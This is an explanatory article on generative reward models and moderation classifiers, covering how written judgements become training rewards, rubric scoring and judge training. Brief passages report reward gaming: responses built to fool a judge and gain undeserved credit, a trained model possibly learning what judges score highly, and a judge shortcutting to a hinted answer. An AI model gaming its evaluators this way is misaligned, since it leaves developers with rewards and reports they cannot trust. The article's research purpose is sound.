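# Generative reward models as judges of AI responses, compared with moderation classifiers

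## What are generative reward models and moderation classifiers?

A generative reward model is a language model that assesses another language model's response by writing a judgement, usually a critique followed by a verdict. Developers convert the verdict into a number, called a reward, and train the other model to increase it. Scalar reward models, an older alternative, return only a number. A moderation classifier also assesses responses, but only for harmful content. It returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", which a live product can use to allow a response, block it or send it for review.

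### One response, three outputs

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) gives a good example of the difference. In a school maths problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The task is to work out how much he saves. The response prices the bundle at $8, adds Netflix to reach $18, and concludes that Tim saves $42. The mistake is to overlook the word "each". Hulu and Disney Plus cost $20 together before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

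A scalar reward model gave this response 0.999, on a scale where 1 means certainly correct. The generative reward model wrote a step-by-step check, marked the $8 line as incorrect, recalculated the bundle's price, and ended with "No" on whether the answer was correct. Its score, averaged over many separately sampled critiques, was 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the two models disagree. Another of their examples is less clear-cut. The response makes a mistake in simplifying the equation of a line, and the scalar model gave it 0.827 while the generative model gave it 0.438. The printed critique catches the error, but the generative model's score is an average over sampled critiques, and one this close to one half means the critiques were far from unanimous.

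For Tim's $42, a moderation classifier would return "safe", with a probability of harm near zero. That would be the right output, because the response is wrong but harmless. A response can also be accurate but harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from a company that makes moderation classifiers, describes a response that opens with a refusal and then explains how people generally do the forbidden thing. The company's classifier should label this response unsafe, even if the explanation is accurate. A reward model trained only on correctness could give it a high score.

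The label applies to the response, not the request. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a response that describes how investigators examine fires is safe. The response to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can include a synthesis route several paragraphs in. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore computes the probability that the text so far is unsafe at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, and the application using it determines what action to take. Other classifiers generate their labels as text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a variant that generates "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", then a harm category, then whether the response was a refusal.

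### Why training needs a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the model under training samples responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. People cannot grade every response at the scale of current training runs. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes a Microsoft AI chart based on a million attempts sampled in a single day of one run. At one minute per attempt, grading them all would take about 16,700 hours, or a day's work for about 2,100 people. One minute is also an optimistic estimate, since the median software-engineering attempt in the chart ran to 249 turns.

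For some tasks, a program can grade a response by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and it takes little compute and is easy to interpret. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiable rewards suit only a narrow range of tasks, which includes mathematics and code but not role-play or social skills. One of the paper's test prompts asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job, and no rule separates a good message from a bad one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, names obtaining accurate rewards outside verifiable questions as a key challenge for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, modern training environments rely heavily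 on language models to grade tasks without verifiable answers.

Developers often combine rules with learned reward models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes rules as the reliable base and learned reward models as the way to capture what people can't write down as rules. Developers collect comparisons because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is effectively impossible to write human values down directly as one reward function.

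### From preference pairs to a number

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, gives an example of a single comparison. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and says it's basically just physics. An annotator picks A, and the pair becomes one training example.

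To get from many such choices to a score, developers usually use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that an annotator picks A over B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network naturally outputs any number, positive or negative, so the scalar reward model works with a score r and sets p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives the usual form:

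P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the model gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a pair that contradicts the current scores changes them more.

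Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score, r.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning without a score for another response to the same prompt. The scalar model in the cable example works differently, although people put it in the same category. Zhang and colleagues trained it on single solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so its 0.999 can be read as a probability without any comparison.

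Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The model gives each response a single score, which rules out circular preferences. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) model the choice between two responses directly, without assuming such a score, and they count this as an advantage. However, the resulting verdicts can be circular, in which case they don't produce a ranking.

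### Judgements in generated text

Mahan and colleagues' judge reads a request and two responses and writes a critique before it names a winner. In one example, the request is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Assistant A answers "Dolphin and shark." Assistant B answers with a sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge first writes that A lacks detail and B gives more information. It then writes that the request was for two species and B gave three, and it picks A. The same kind of model, prompted to judge but without the special training, described B's list as more comprehensive and possibly more helpful.

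This is pairwise judging. A judge can also work pointwise, evaluating one response on its own. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a rating such as 3 out of 5 as the typical form of pointwise verdict. Unlike a number alone, a critique can also include suggestions for improvement.

A critique is easier to inspect than a number, but it may not be the reason for the verdict. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a judge correctly picks the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but its critique calls both factually correct. The human reviewer had marked the losing answer down for historical inaccuracies, a mistake in the critique that checking only the verdict would not have revealed.

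Researchers disagree on how much text a reward model has to write to count as generative. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines generative models by the critiques they add, and *RRC* (2026) contrasts natural-language generation with direct scalar scoring. Both descriptions, read strictly, would exclude the simplest model of Zhang and colleagues, which generates a single "Yes" or "No" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Pan and colleagues count such models as one of two kinds of generative model, the other being models that write critiques.

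Sources also disagree about whether a generative reward model must be trained for the job. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for one practice. Zhang and colleagues reserve "LLM-as-a-Judge" for an off-the-shelf model that has only been prompted, and find that such judges usually do worse on reasoning tasks than models trained to judge. The broad definition is more practical. It includes any reward model that gives its judgement in generated tokens, however many it uses. A prompted judge becomes a generative reward model when a developer uses its verdicts in training.

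### Three properties that the names run together

The terms "generative reward model" and "moderation classifier" describe different properties of a system more than they name two kinds of system. "Generative" refers to the form of the output, "reward" to where the output goes, and "moderation" to both what is being judged and where in a live product the judging usually happens. A system can therefore fit both names.

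The output may be a number, a label or text. The standard for judging may come from human preferences, a rubric (a list of criteria) or a safety policy (written rules on which content is allowed). For mathematics, it may simply be the right answer. The judging may happen in training or on live traffic. In training, the algorithm often has several responses to the same prompt and can learn from their order alone. A live product has only one response to judge, so it needs a yes-or-no decision, with a threshold and the error rates that result from it. A judge that can only compare pairs of responses cannot make that decision as it stands.

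| System | Form of output | Source of the standard | Usual point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number | Human preference pairs | Training |
| Trained generative reward model | Critique, then verdict | Preference labels or known correct answers | Training |
| Prompted judge | Explanation, then verdict | Criteria written in the prompt | Evaluation, or training if the verdict becomes a reward |
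| One-token guard model | One label token with its probability | Safety policy | Live traffic |
| Reasoning guard | Reasoning, then label | Safety policy | Live traffic |

A guard model is a language model adapted to work as a moderation classifier. One-token guard models work like Zhang and colleagues' one-token reward model. Both use the probability of a particular next word, but the guard model is asked about safety instead of correctness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks requests before they reach the main model. Its makers call it a generative classifier because it writes its label, which combines a verdict with a category, instead of using a fixed classification layer. HaloGuard 2.0 does a related job for the same company under the same written rules, but it has a fixed classification layer and so is not generative.

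Reasoning guards look even more like generative reward models. *ProGuard* (2025) is a guard model for text and images, trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It labels the request, and the response if there is one, as safe or unsafe. If either is unsafe, it also picks a category from a fixed list, or makes up a category name if nothing on the list fits. Apart from the subject matter, this is close to what a pointwise generative reward model does.

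Point of use is the easiest property to change. The Qwen team designed Qwen3Guard as a moderation classifier, but used the judgements of its label-writing version as a feedback signal in reinforcement learning. They report that the trained model became substantially safer and kept its overall helpfulness. In that experiment, the classifier was effectively a generative reward model. The standard is almost as easy to change in some systems. Lenin and colleagues list several recent guards, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard, that accept a deployer-written policy at the time of use.

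A claim that generative judges beat classifiers is incomplete without details of the comparison. It could mean that written reasoning helps when both systems apply the same safety policy, or that a model trained on human preferences did better than one trained on harm categories. In the second case, the written reasoning may not have contributed to the result.

### History

Christiano, Leike and colleagues published an early version of reinforcement learning from human comparisons in 2017. In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for language models, which were fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model built from comparisons. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues prompted existing models to judge chat responses. Mahan and colleagues report that these judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often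 as experts agreed with one another. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues recast reward modelling as next-token prediction, the usual language-model objective, arguing that scalar reward models left the ability to generate text unused. Mahan and colleagues applied a similar idea to preference pairs that October. LlamaGuard had already taken a step in this direction for moderation in 2023, by instructing a language model to label harmful content.

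## How does a written judgement become a reward?

A training algorithm needs one number per response, but a judge produces words. The simplest conversion uses the probability of a single word as the reward, while more elaborate ones combine many separate judgements. In the formulas below, x is the request, y is the response and r is the reward.

### The probability of one word

Before a language model generates a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest judge of Zhang and colleagues uses one of those probabilities as the reward. Its prompt contains the request, the response and an instruction I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is

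r = p("Yes" | x, y, I)

Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", and every other token is too unlikely to matter. Then r = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / 9.04 = 0.82.

The probability of "Yes" carries more information than the word itself. With logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.9 for "No", "Yes" would still be the most likely word, but the reward would be only 0.52. A judge that calls five responses correct can therefore rank them by that probability.

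The arithmetic is very close to that of a scalar reward model. When only two words are considered, r equals σ(2.0 − 0.5), and σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry model applies to the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues found that this judge did about as well as a scalar model or slightly better, which isn't surprising given this similarity. Letting the judge write before it answered produced a larger gain.

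### Critiques and averages

In the second method, the judge writes a critique v and then answers the same yes-or-no question, so the probability of "Yes" now depends on the critique as well. Critiques vary from sample to sample, and any of them can contain a mistake. The developer therefore samples K critiques and averages the results:

r = (1/K) × Σ p("Yes" | x, y, v_i, I), summed over critiques i = 1 to K

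If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the reward is their average, 0.70. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although counting verdicts would give two votes out of three, or 0.67.

The researchers normally averaged 32 critiques. One wrong solution in the paper averaged 0.25, as it would if about eight of the 32 critiques had accepted the answer outright. A single critique would therefore have been a risky basis for a reward.

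### The founding experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their judges with best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the final answer. They measured the share of problems for which this answer was correct.

Two tasks involved manipulating strings: joining the last letters of a list of words, and sorting words. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. For mathematics, they trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and were tested on further GSM8K problems, 500 competition problems from the harder MATH set, and the mathematics questions in the MMLU exam collection.

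The judges were Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A program wrote the training critiques for the string tasks. For mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and the critiques. It was given a correct reference solution for each critique, and the researchers then discarded critiques that reached the wrong verdict. Without the reference solutions, many bad critiques would have passed this filter, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The judges were never given the reference solutions. They were also trained to write correct solutions, which made them better at checking solutions, although too much of this training made them worse.

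The main baseline was a scalar model like the one in the cable example. The other baselines were a verifier trained on preference pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to judge with 32 critiques per solution, and taking the most common answer without a judge.

The paper's headline gains are from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 5% to 45.3% on the string tasks. Both are measured against the solution-writing model with no judge to choose among its attempts, so they include any improvement that a scalar model would also have achieved. The MMLU results separate that improvement from what the generative judge adds.

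| MMLU subject | No judge | Scalar model | Judge with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the scalar model alone provided 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained, and the critiques added the other 3.5. The critiques added less in easier subjects. They seem to have helped most on problems very different from the grade-school material both judges had trained on.

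On GSM8K, averaging over two sampled critiques worked better than using one critique written by always choosing the most likely token, and more samples improved results further. The trained Gemma judges also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, when both used the same number of critiques.

On MATH, the judge with critiques matched the scalar model's best-of-32 result using about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. This comparison leaves out the extra work of judging. At 32 critiques per solution, the judge writes 160 critiques for five solutions, while the scalar model scores all 32 of its solutions without writing any.

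The experiment used models that are now more than two years old, and it only tested choosing among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. Researchers have since used written judgements as training rewards, which exposed a weakness in the probability score.

*RRC*, the August 2026 paper on ranking-based reward construction, tested a judge that writes a critique before rating a single response. The probability of the favourable verdict was below 0.1 for 42.3% of responses, above 0.9 for 46.0%, and in between for only 11.7%. The probabilities are so extreme because the verdict usually follows from the critique already written. Two good responses may therefore both score nearly 1 even if one is clearly better, which gives the training algorithm almost no difference to learn from.

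### Pairwise verdicts and position bias

A pairwise judge can often say which of two good responses is better, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first in the prompt. This tendency is position bias. A developer can measure and reduce it by judging each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and averaging:

s = ½ × [p(A wins | A first) + p(A wins | A second)]

If a judge always gives the first response a probability of 0.8, judging the pair in both orders produces 0.8 and 0.2 for A, and the average of 0.5 correctly shows no preference. If the two results are 0.8 and 0.4, position still has an effect, but the average of 0.6 favours A. If the judge returns only the name of the better response, the developer can count a win when both orders agree and a tie when they don't.

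Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. *RRC* avoids the extra calls by assigning the two positions at random. Over many comparisons, the position bias should not favour any particular response, but each verdict is still biased. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) avoid the problem by having their judge score each response alone.

### From wins to rewards

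*RRC* trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely.

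To get a reward from pairwise verdicts, *RRC* has the judge compare every pair in the group and counts wins:

r_i = α × (number of other responses that response i beats)

The constant α is 0.1 in the main experiments. If four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages give the algorithm a clear order to learn from, even if the judge was almost certain of every verdict.

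The judge's verdicts may be circular. Suppose it compares each pair of responses eight times and prefers A to B by 8 votes to 0, B to C by 7 to 1, and C to A by 5 to 3. *RRC* accepts the most decisive results first and drops any later result that contradicts them. Here it drops the preference for C over A and ranks the responses A, B, C. Without this step, the score on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, fell by 0.6 points with a small judge and 1.9 with a larger one.

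*RRC* argues that win counts also show how much better one response is than another. That is doubtful when the ranking has no cycles or ties, because eight responses then always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different in quality.

The paper's second method handles this better by comparing each response with a fixed set of other responses, called anchors, and counting how many it beats. Four responses might beat 7, 7, 6 and 1 of eight anchors, which shows that three are close together and one is far behind. The anchors come from a reference model that stays the same throughout training. If they came from the model being trained, they would improve along with it, and a response of constant quality would get a lower and lower reward. Fixed anchors also have a limit, because once every response in a group beats all of them, the rewards are equal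 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Comparing m responses with one another takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, and comparing them with n anchors takes m × n. For a group of eight responses, anchors need fewer comparisons only if there are three or fewer of them. *RRC* presents anchors as the method that takes less computation, but its main setting uses eight responses and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28.

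In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was trained with judges of the same size. The scalar and generative judges were trained on the same 40,500 human preferences, and the generative judges were also trained on the annotators' written reasons. On AlpacaEval2, a language model compares the trained model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins.

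| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict token | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other samples | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

The ranking methods' advantage doesn't seem to come from extra judge calls. In a test with smaller judges, *RRC* gave the probability method as many calls as the ranking methods. The probability method reached 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while the ranking methods reached 36.4% using wins within the group and 35.8% using wins against anchors.

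A language model assigns the AlpacaEval2 score, and the researchers used the same procedure to choose which checkpoint to keep, so part of the gain could come from learning to write what such judges score highly. The results on 500 MATH problems are better evidence that the model itself improved, because those problems have known answers. Accuracy rose from 41.2% with token probabilities to 47.8% with anchors.

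### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrow ones. The judge gives criterion k a score s_k, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and each criterion has a weight w_k:

r = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

If a user asks for a summary in Spanish of at most 100 words, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to writing in Spanish, 2 to the word limit and 1 to a friendly tone. A friendly Spanish summary of 140 words passes the first and third criteria and fails the second, so its reward is (3 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 0.67.

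A score of 0.67 may be far too high for the 140-word summary if the user needs 100 words. A weighted average lets success on some criteria make up for failure on others, and developers prevent this in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Huawei built for tasks with images and text. It labels each criterion as essential or additional, and gives no reward if a response fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If the word limit is essential, the summary gets 0.

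Liu and Wang use a softer scoring method. A response earns one point for each requirement it meets, which they call a hard rule. The judge also gives a score from 0 to 100 for each quality that comes in degrees, and the average of these scores, divided by 101, is added to the total. This adds less than one point, so high quality scores can't make up for a missed hard rule. A response that meets two hard rules and has perfect quality scores gets 2 + 100/101, or about 2.99, while one that meets three and has quality scores of 0 gets 3.00.

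Scores can also bunch together. On a text-similarity check, a response with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group before adding them up. If every response in the group is above the pass threshold, the new scores range from 0.5 to 1, so 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every response is below it, they range from 0 to 0.5, so that stretching can't turn failures into passes.

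### Who writes the rubric?

Experts can write rubrics, but language models usually do, because a training run may need a separate rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts. Yu and colleagues have several frontier models propose criteria independently, and a further stage merges the proposals into one list.

Many systems show the rubric writer a good and a bad response and ask what separates them. Liu and Wang object that this hides any requirement that both responses meet or both violate. If both example summaries are in Spanish, as requested, the comparison gives no reason to list Spanish as a criterion, and the rubric could fail to penalize a later response in English. Their rubric writer therefore sees only the request. It works out what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how a response could look relevant but fail, and then writes one list of criteria for judging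 every response to that request.

### Tools for checking

Some criteria are hard to check by reading. In one of Liu and Wang's test cases, the user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Response A contains 16 and response B contains 13. A pairwise judge from an earlier rubric system, relying on reading alone, picked B in all three repeats whichever response came first, so swapping the order would not have exposed the error. Liu and Wang's judge wrote a one-line program to count the letters and picked A in all six runs.

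Liu and Wang's judge can run up to three short programs per response. It uses them for whatever can be computed from the text, such as word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic, and judges qualities like relevance or style by reading the response itself. These programs can't establish whether a claim about the world is true. For that, they point to other systems whose judges search for evidence or use an agent to gather it.

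When a criterion has a definite target, such as a time or a number, Yu and colleagues use a language model only to extract the value from the response, and a fixed program compares that value with the target. The model doesn't see the target, because it might copy it instead of finding what the response actually contains. It also doesn't see the image that the question is about, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

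They tested these precautions on 1,000 responses built to fail, including some that discuss the right answer but never commit to it. On the uncommitted responses, the full system wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of the checks. That rate was 15.7% when the model could see the targets and 15.1% without the comparison program. On responses written to fool the judge, the full system still gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed between versions, so testing only on those would not have shown most of the benefit.

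### Judging against a reference answer

A judge's task is much easier if it has the correct answer, because it then only has to decide whether the response reaches the same conclusion. A rule-based checker does the same for verifiable rewards, but a language model can also recognise the same answer in different words.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected school mathematics problems and college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, all with expert-written answers. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the college questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The reference answers for high-school mathematics averaged 54 words, compared with one word in GSM8K.

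Their judge reads the question, the reference answer a and the last step of the response, written y_T, and returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match without a critique. The reward can be that digit, or the probability behind it:

r = p(1 | x, a, y_T) if the verdict is 1, and r = 1 − p(0 | x, a, y_T) if the verdict is 0

If the judge gives a verdict of 0 with a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.3. This is also verdict-token scoring, but with a reference answer added to the prompt.

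Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with this judge and, for comparison, with a rule that looked for the reference answer inside the response. With one of their three training algorithms, the model reached 63.0% accuracy in mathematics when trained with the judge and 58.5% when trained with the rule. On the college questions, it reached 26.3% with the rule, 28.1% with the judge's digit and 30.0% with the judge's probability. Another algorithm showed no benefit from using the probability instead of the digit, so there is weaker evidence for using the probability than for using the judge.

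The gap between the rule-trained and judge-trained models depended on the amount of training data. With 60,000 mathematics examples, the rule-trained model scored 63.1% and the judge-trained model 63.6%. With 100,000, the rule-trained model fell to 51.7%, while the judge-trained model rose to 65.0%.

These comparisons may favour the small judge somewhat, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba, both graded the final tests and supplied the verdicts that the judge learned from. Qwen's grades agreed closely with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the whole gain is unlikely to come from learning to match one grader.

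Somebody has to supply a reference answer for every question, and many open-ended requests have no single correct answer. This judge also evaluates only the last step, so a response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still receives the full reward.

### What the number leaves out

A one-token judge gives no reasons. If it returns 0.82 for a wrong answer, a reviewer can't tell whether the error came from a missed calculation, a misread question or a guess. Adding a critique gives the reviewer something to inspect, but *RRC* found that it also pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

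Pairwise verdicts rank responses without measuring how good they are. The best of eight bad responses wins seven comparisons and gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. A pairwise judge therefore can't approve or block a single response in a live product. Comparing every response with a fixed set of anchor responses partly solves this, since beating six of eight anchors always means the same thing, but the score is still only relative to those anchors.

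A rubric doesn't measure qualities it doesn't list, and rubrics written by models leave out many that experts include. Liu and Wang compared their model-written rubrics with expert rubrics for the same prompts. Their best rubric-writing model included 31% of the experts' criteria for chat requests and 47% for requests with detailed instructions. It still did better than the two earlier systems they tested.

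Further training to make the rubrics better at picking the preferred response reduced these figures to 27% and 39%. That training gave no reward for ties, so it favoured graded qualities, which separate responses more often than pass-or-fail rules do. In many rubrics, general criteria such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. A judge that applied such a rubric correctly could give full marks to an accurate summary in English even if the prompt required Spanish.

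## How is a generative reward model trained?

A generative reward model has to learn to pick the better response and explain the choice. Developers usually have correct answers only for the choice, so most training methods work around the lack of correct explanations.

### The training data

Most generative judges, like most scalar reward models, learn from preference pairs. For *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew about 109,000 pairs from four public collections covering conversation, mathematics and code. Some labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of which response is better. The makers of the code collection knew the better response in advance because they added bugs to programs and paired the broken versions with corrected ones.

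Few preference datasets record why one response was judged better than another. HelpSteer3 is an exception, because its professional annotators also wrote down their reasons. With most other datasets, a program can check a judge's verdict against the label, but it has no reference critique for checking the judge's reasoning.

### Three ways to learn from a known winner

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on verdicts. The judge reads the pair and is trained to predict the correct label as the next word, with the same logarithmic penalty that scalar reward models use. Zhang and colleagues trained their one-word "Yes" or "No" judge this way. The method needs no critiques, but it doesn't teach the judge to write them.

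To teach a judge to write critiques, a developer can have a stronger model write some, keep those that reach the right verdict, and train the judge to imitate them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of fiction this way in *Rewarding Creativity*. They had more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each labelled with a professional screenwriter's preference but no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the stories in each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers kept a critique only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed. Checking both orders makes the filter stricter, since two independent random guesses would both be right only a quarter of the time. But the filter also removes pairs on which Gemini and the screenwriters disagree, which may be the ones the judge most needs to learn from.

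Reinforcement learning can use those pairs because it needs only the label. The judge writes its own critiques, and a program rewards every critique that ends in the right verdict. This is a verifiable reward, used here to train the judge itself. Developers of reasoning guards use the same approach with safety labels. Li and colleagues trained the fiction judge on the pairs that had failed the filter, plus others on which several frontier models agreed in both orders. It agreed with professional screenwriters 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

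### One step of reinforcement learning

Most of the judges in this section learn through GRPO. Suppose a judge writes eight critiques of the same pair and six of them reach the right verdict. Those six get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433, so the advantages are:

- right verdict: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58
- wrong verdict: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

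The update makes the six right critiques more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Each wrong critique has three times the weight of a right one because there are a third as many. With seven right verdicts out of eight, the advantages would be +0.38 for each right critique and −2.65 for the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues had their partly trained judge evaluate each remaining pair eight times and kept only the pairs it got right between two and six times, because the judge learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. They used 5,000 of these pairs for reinforcement learning.

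The fiction judge's reward during training also depended on its confidence. Li and colleagues measured how spread out the judge's word probabilities were and counted an output as confident if the spread was no greater than the batch median. A wrong verdict got −1.5 if the judge was confident and −1 if it was uncertain. A right verdict got +0.5 if the judge was confident and +1.5 if it was uncertain, so that training would focus less on what the judge could already do.

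### DeepSeek-GRM

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues combined imitation learning and reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters built on Google's Gemma 2. For each prompt, it writes a set of principles, applies them to the responses in a critique, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because each response gets its own score, the same format works for one, two or several responses.

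The principles work much like a rubric. To test whether they help, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and judge with them, then kept the principles that led to the right verdict. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma 2's accuracy was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Filtering requires knowing the right verdict in advance, so a judge couldn't do it on new prompts and would have to learn to write good principles without it.

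Liu and colleagues developed a method for this called self-principled critique tuning, which starts by training the reward model to imitate an existing model's correct judgements. The existing model judged each training example several times, and the researchers discarded the incorrect judgements. They also discarded examples that it got right every time, since these were too easy. Because the model rarely succeeded on some hard examples, the researchers also sampled judgements with the best response named in the prompt. With this hint, the model sometimes took a shortcut to the known answer instead of reasoning towards it, especially on reasoning tasks.

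The second stage is GRPO. A judgement gets +1 if it gives the best response the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, the judgement has to match the known score exactly to get +1. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the starting model. The researchers set this penalty high to keep the output format intact and avoid severe biases.

Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 68.8% after the first stage and 69.9% after the second. Without principles, the fully trained judge reached only 67.5%. Even without the filtered critiques, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model trained only on general instructions from 66.1% to 68.7%.

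### More judgements instead of a larger judge

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. If three judgements give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6, the first judgement is a tie, but A wins on total score by 21 to 20. One judgement can give only ten different scores, but the sum of 32 judgements can be any whole number from 32 to 320. The responses appear in a new random order each time, which reduces position bias.

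Some of the judgements will be bad, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar reward model to predict whether a judgement is correct. Only the half of the judgements that this model rates most likely to be correct count towards the total.

| Judgements per example | All counted | Best-rated half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Filtering eight judgements worked better than adding up all 32. Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first eight judgements, and going to 32 added less than a point in either column.

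The researchers also trained larger judges, up to 671 billion parameters, and compared them on one benchmark, Reward Bench. The 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0% with one judgement, 88.5% with 32, and 90.4% with 32 and the filter. It roughly matched a single judgement from the largest model when it used 32 judgements without the filter, and it outperformed that model when it used only eight with the filter.

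By sampling 32 judgements from the smaller model, a developer can get a similar result without training or hosting a model as large as the largest one. This probably takes more computation than a single judgement from the largest model, which is a mixture-of-experts model and so uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Right verdicts from poor critiques

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. When the guess is right, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of the output, so a false statement in the critique becomes more likely along with the correct verdict. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where there are many possible answers and bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one.

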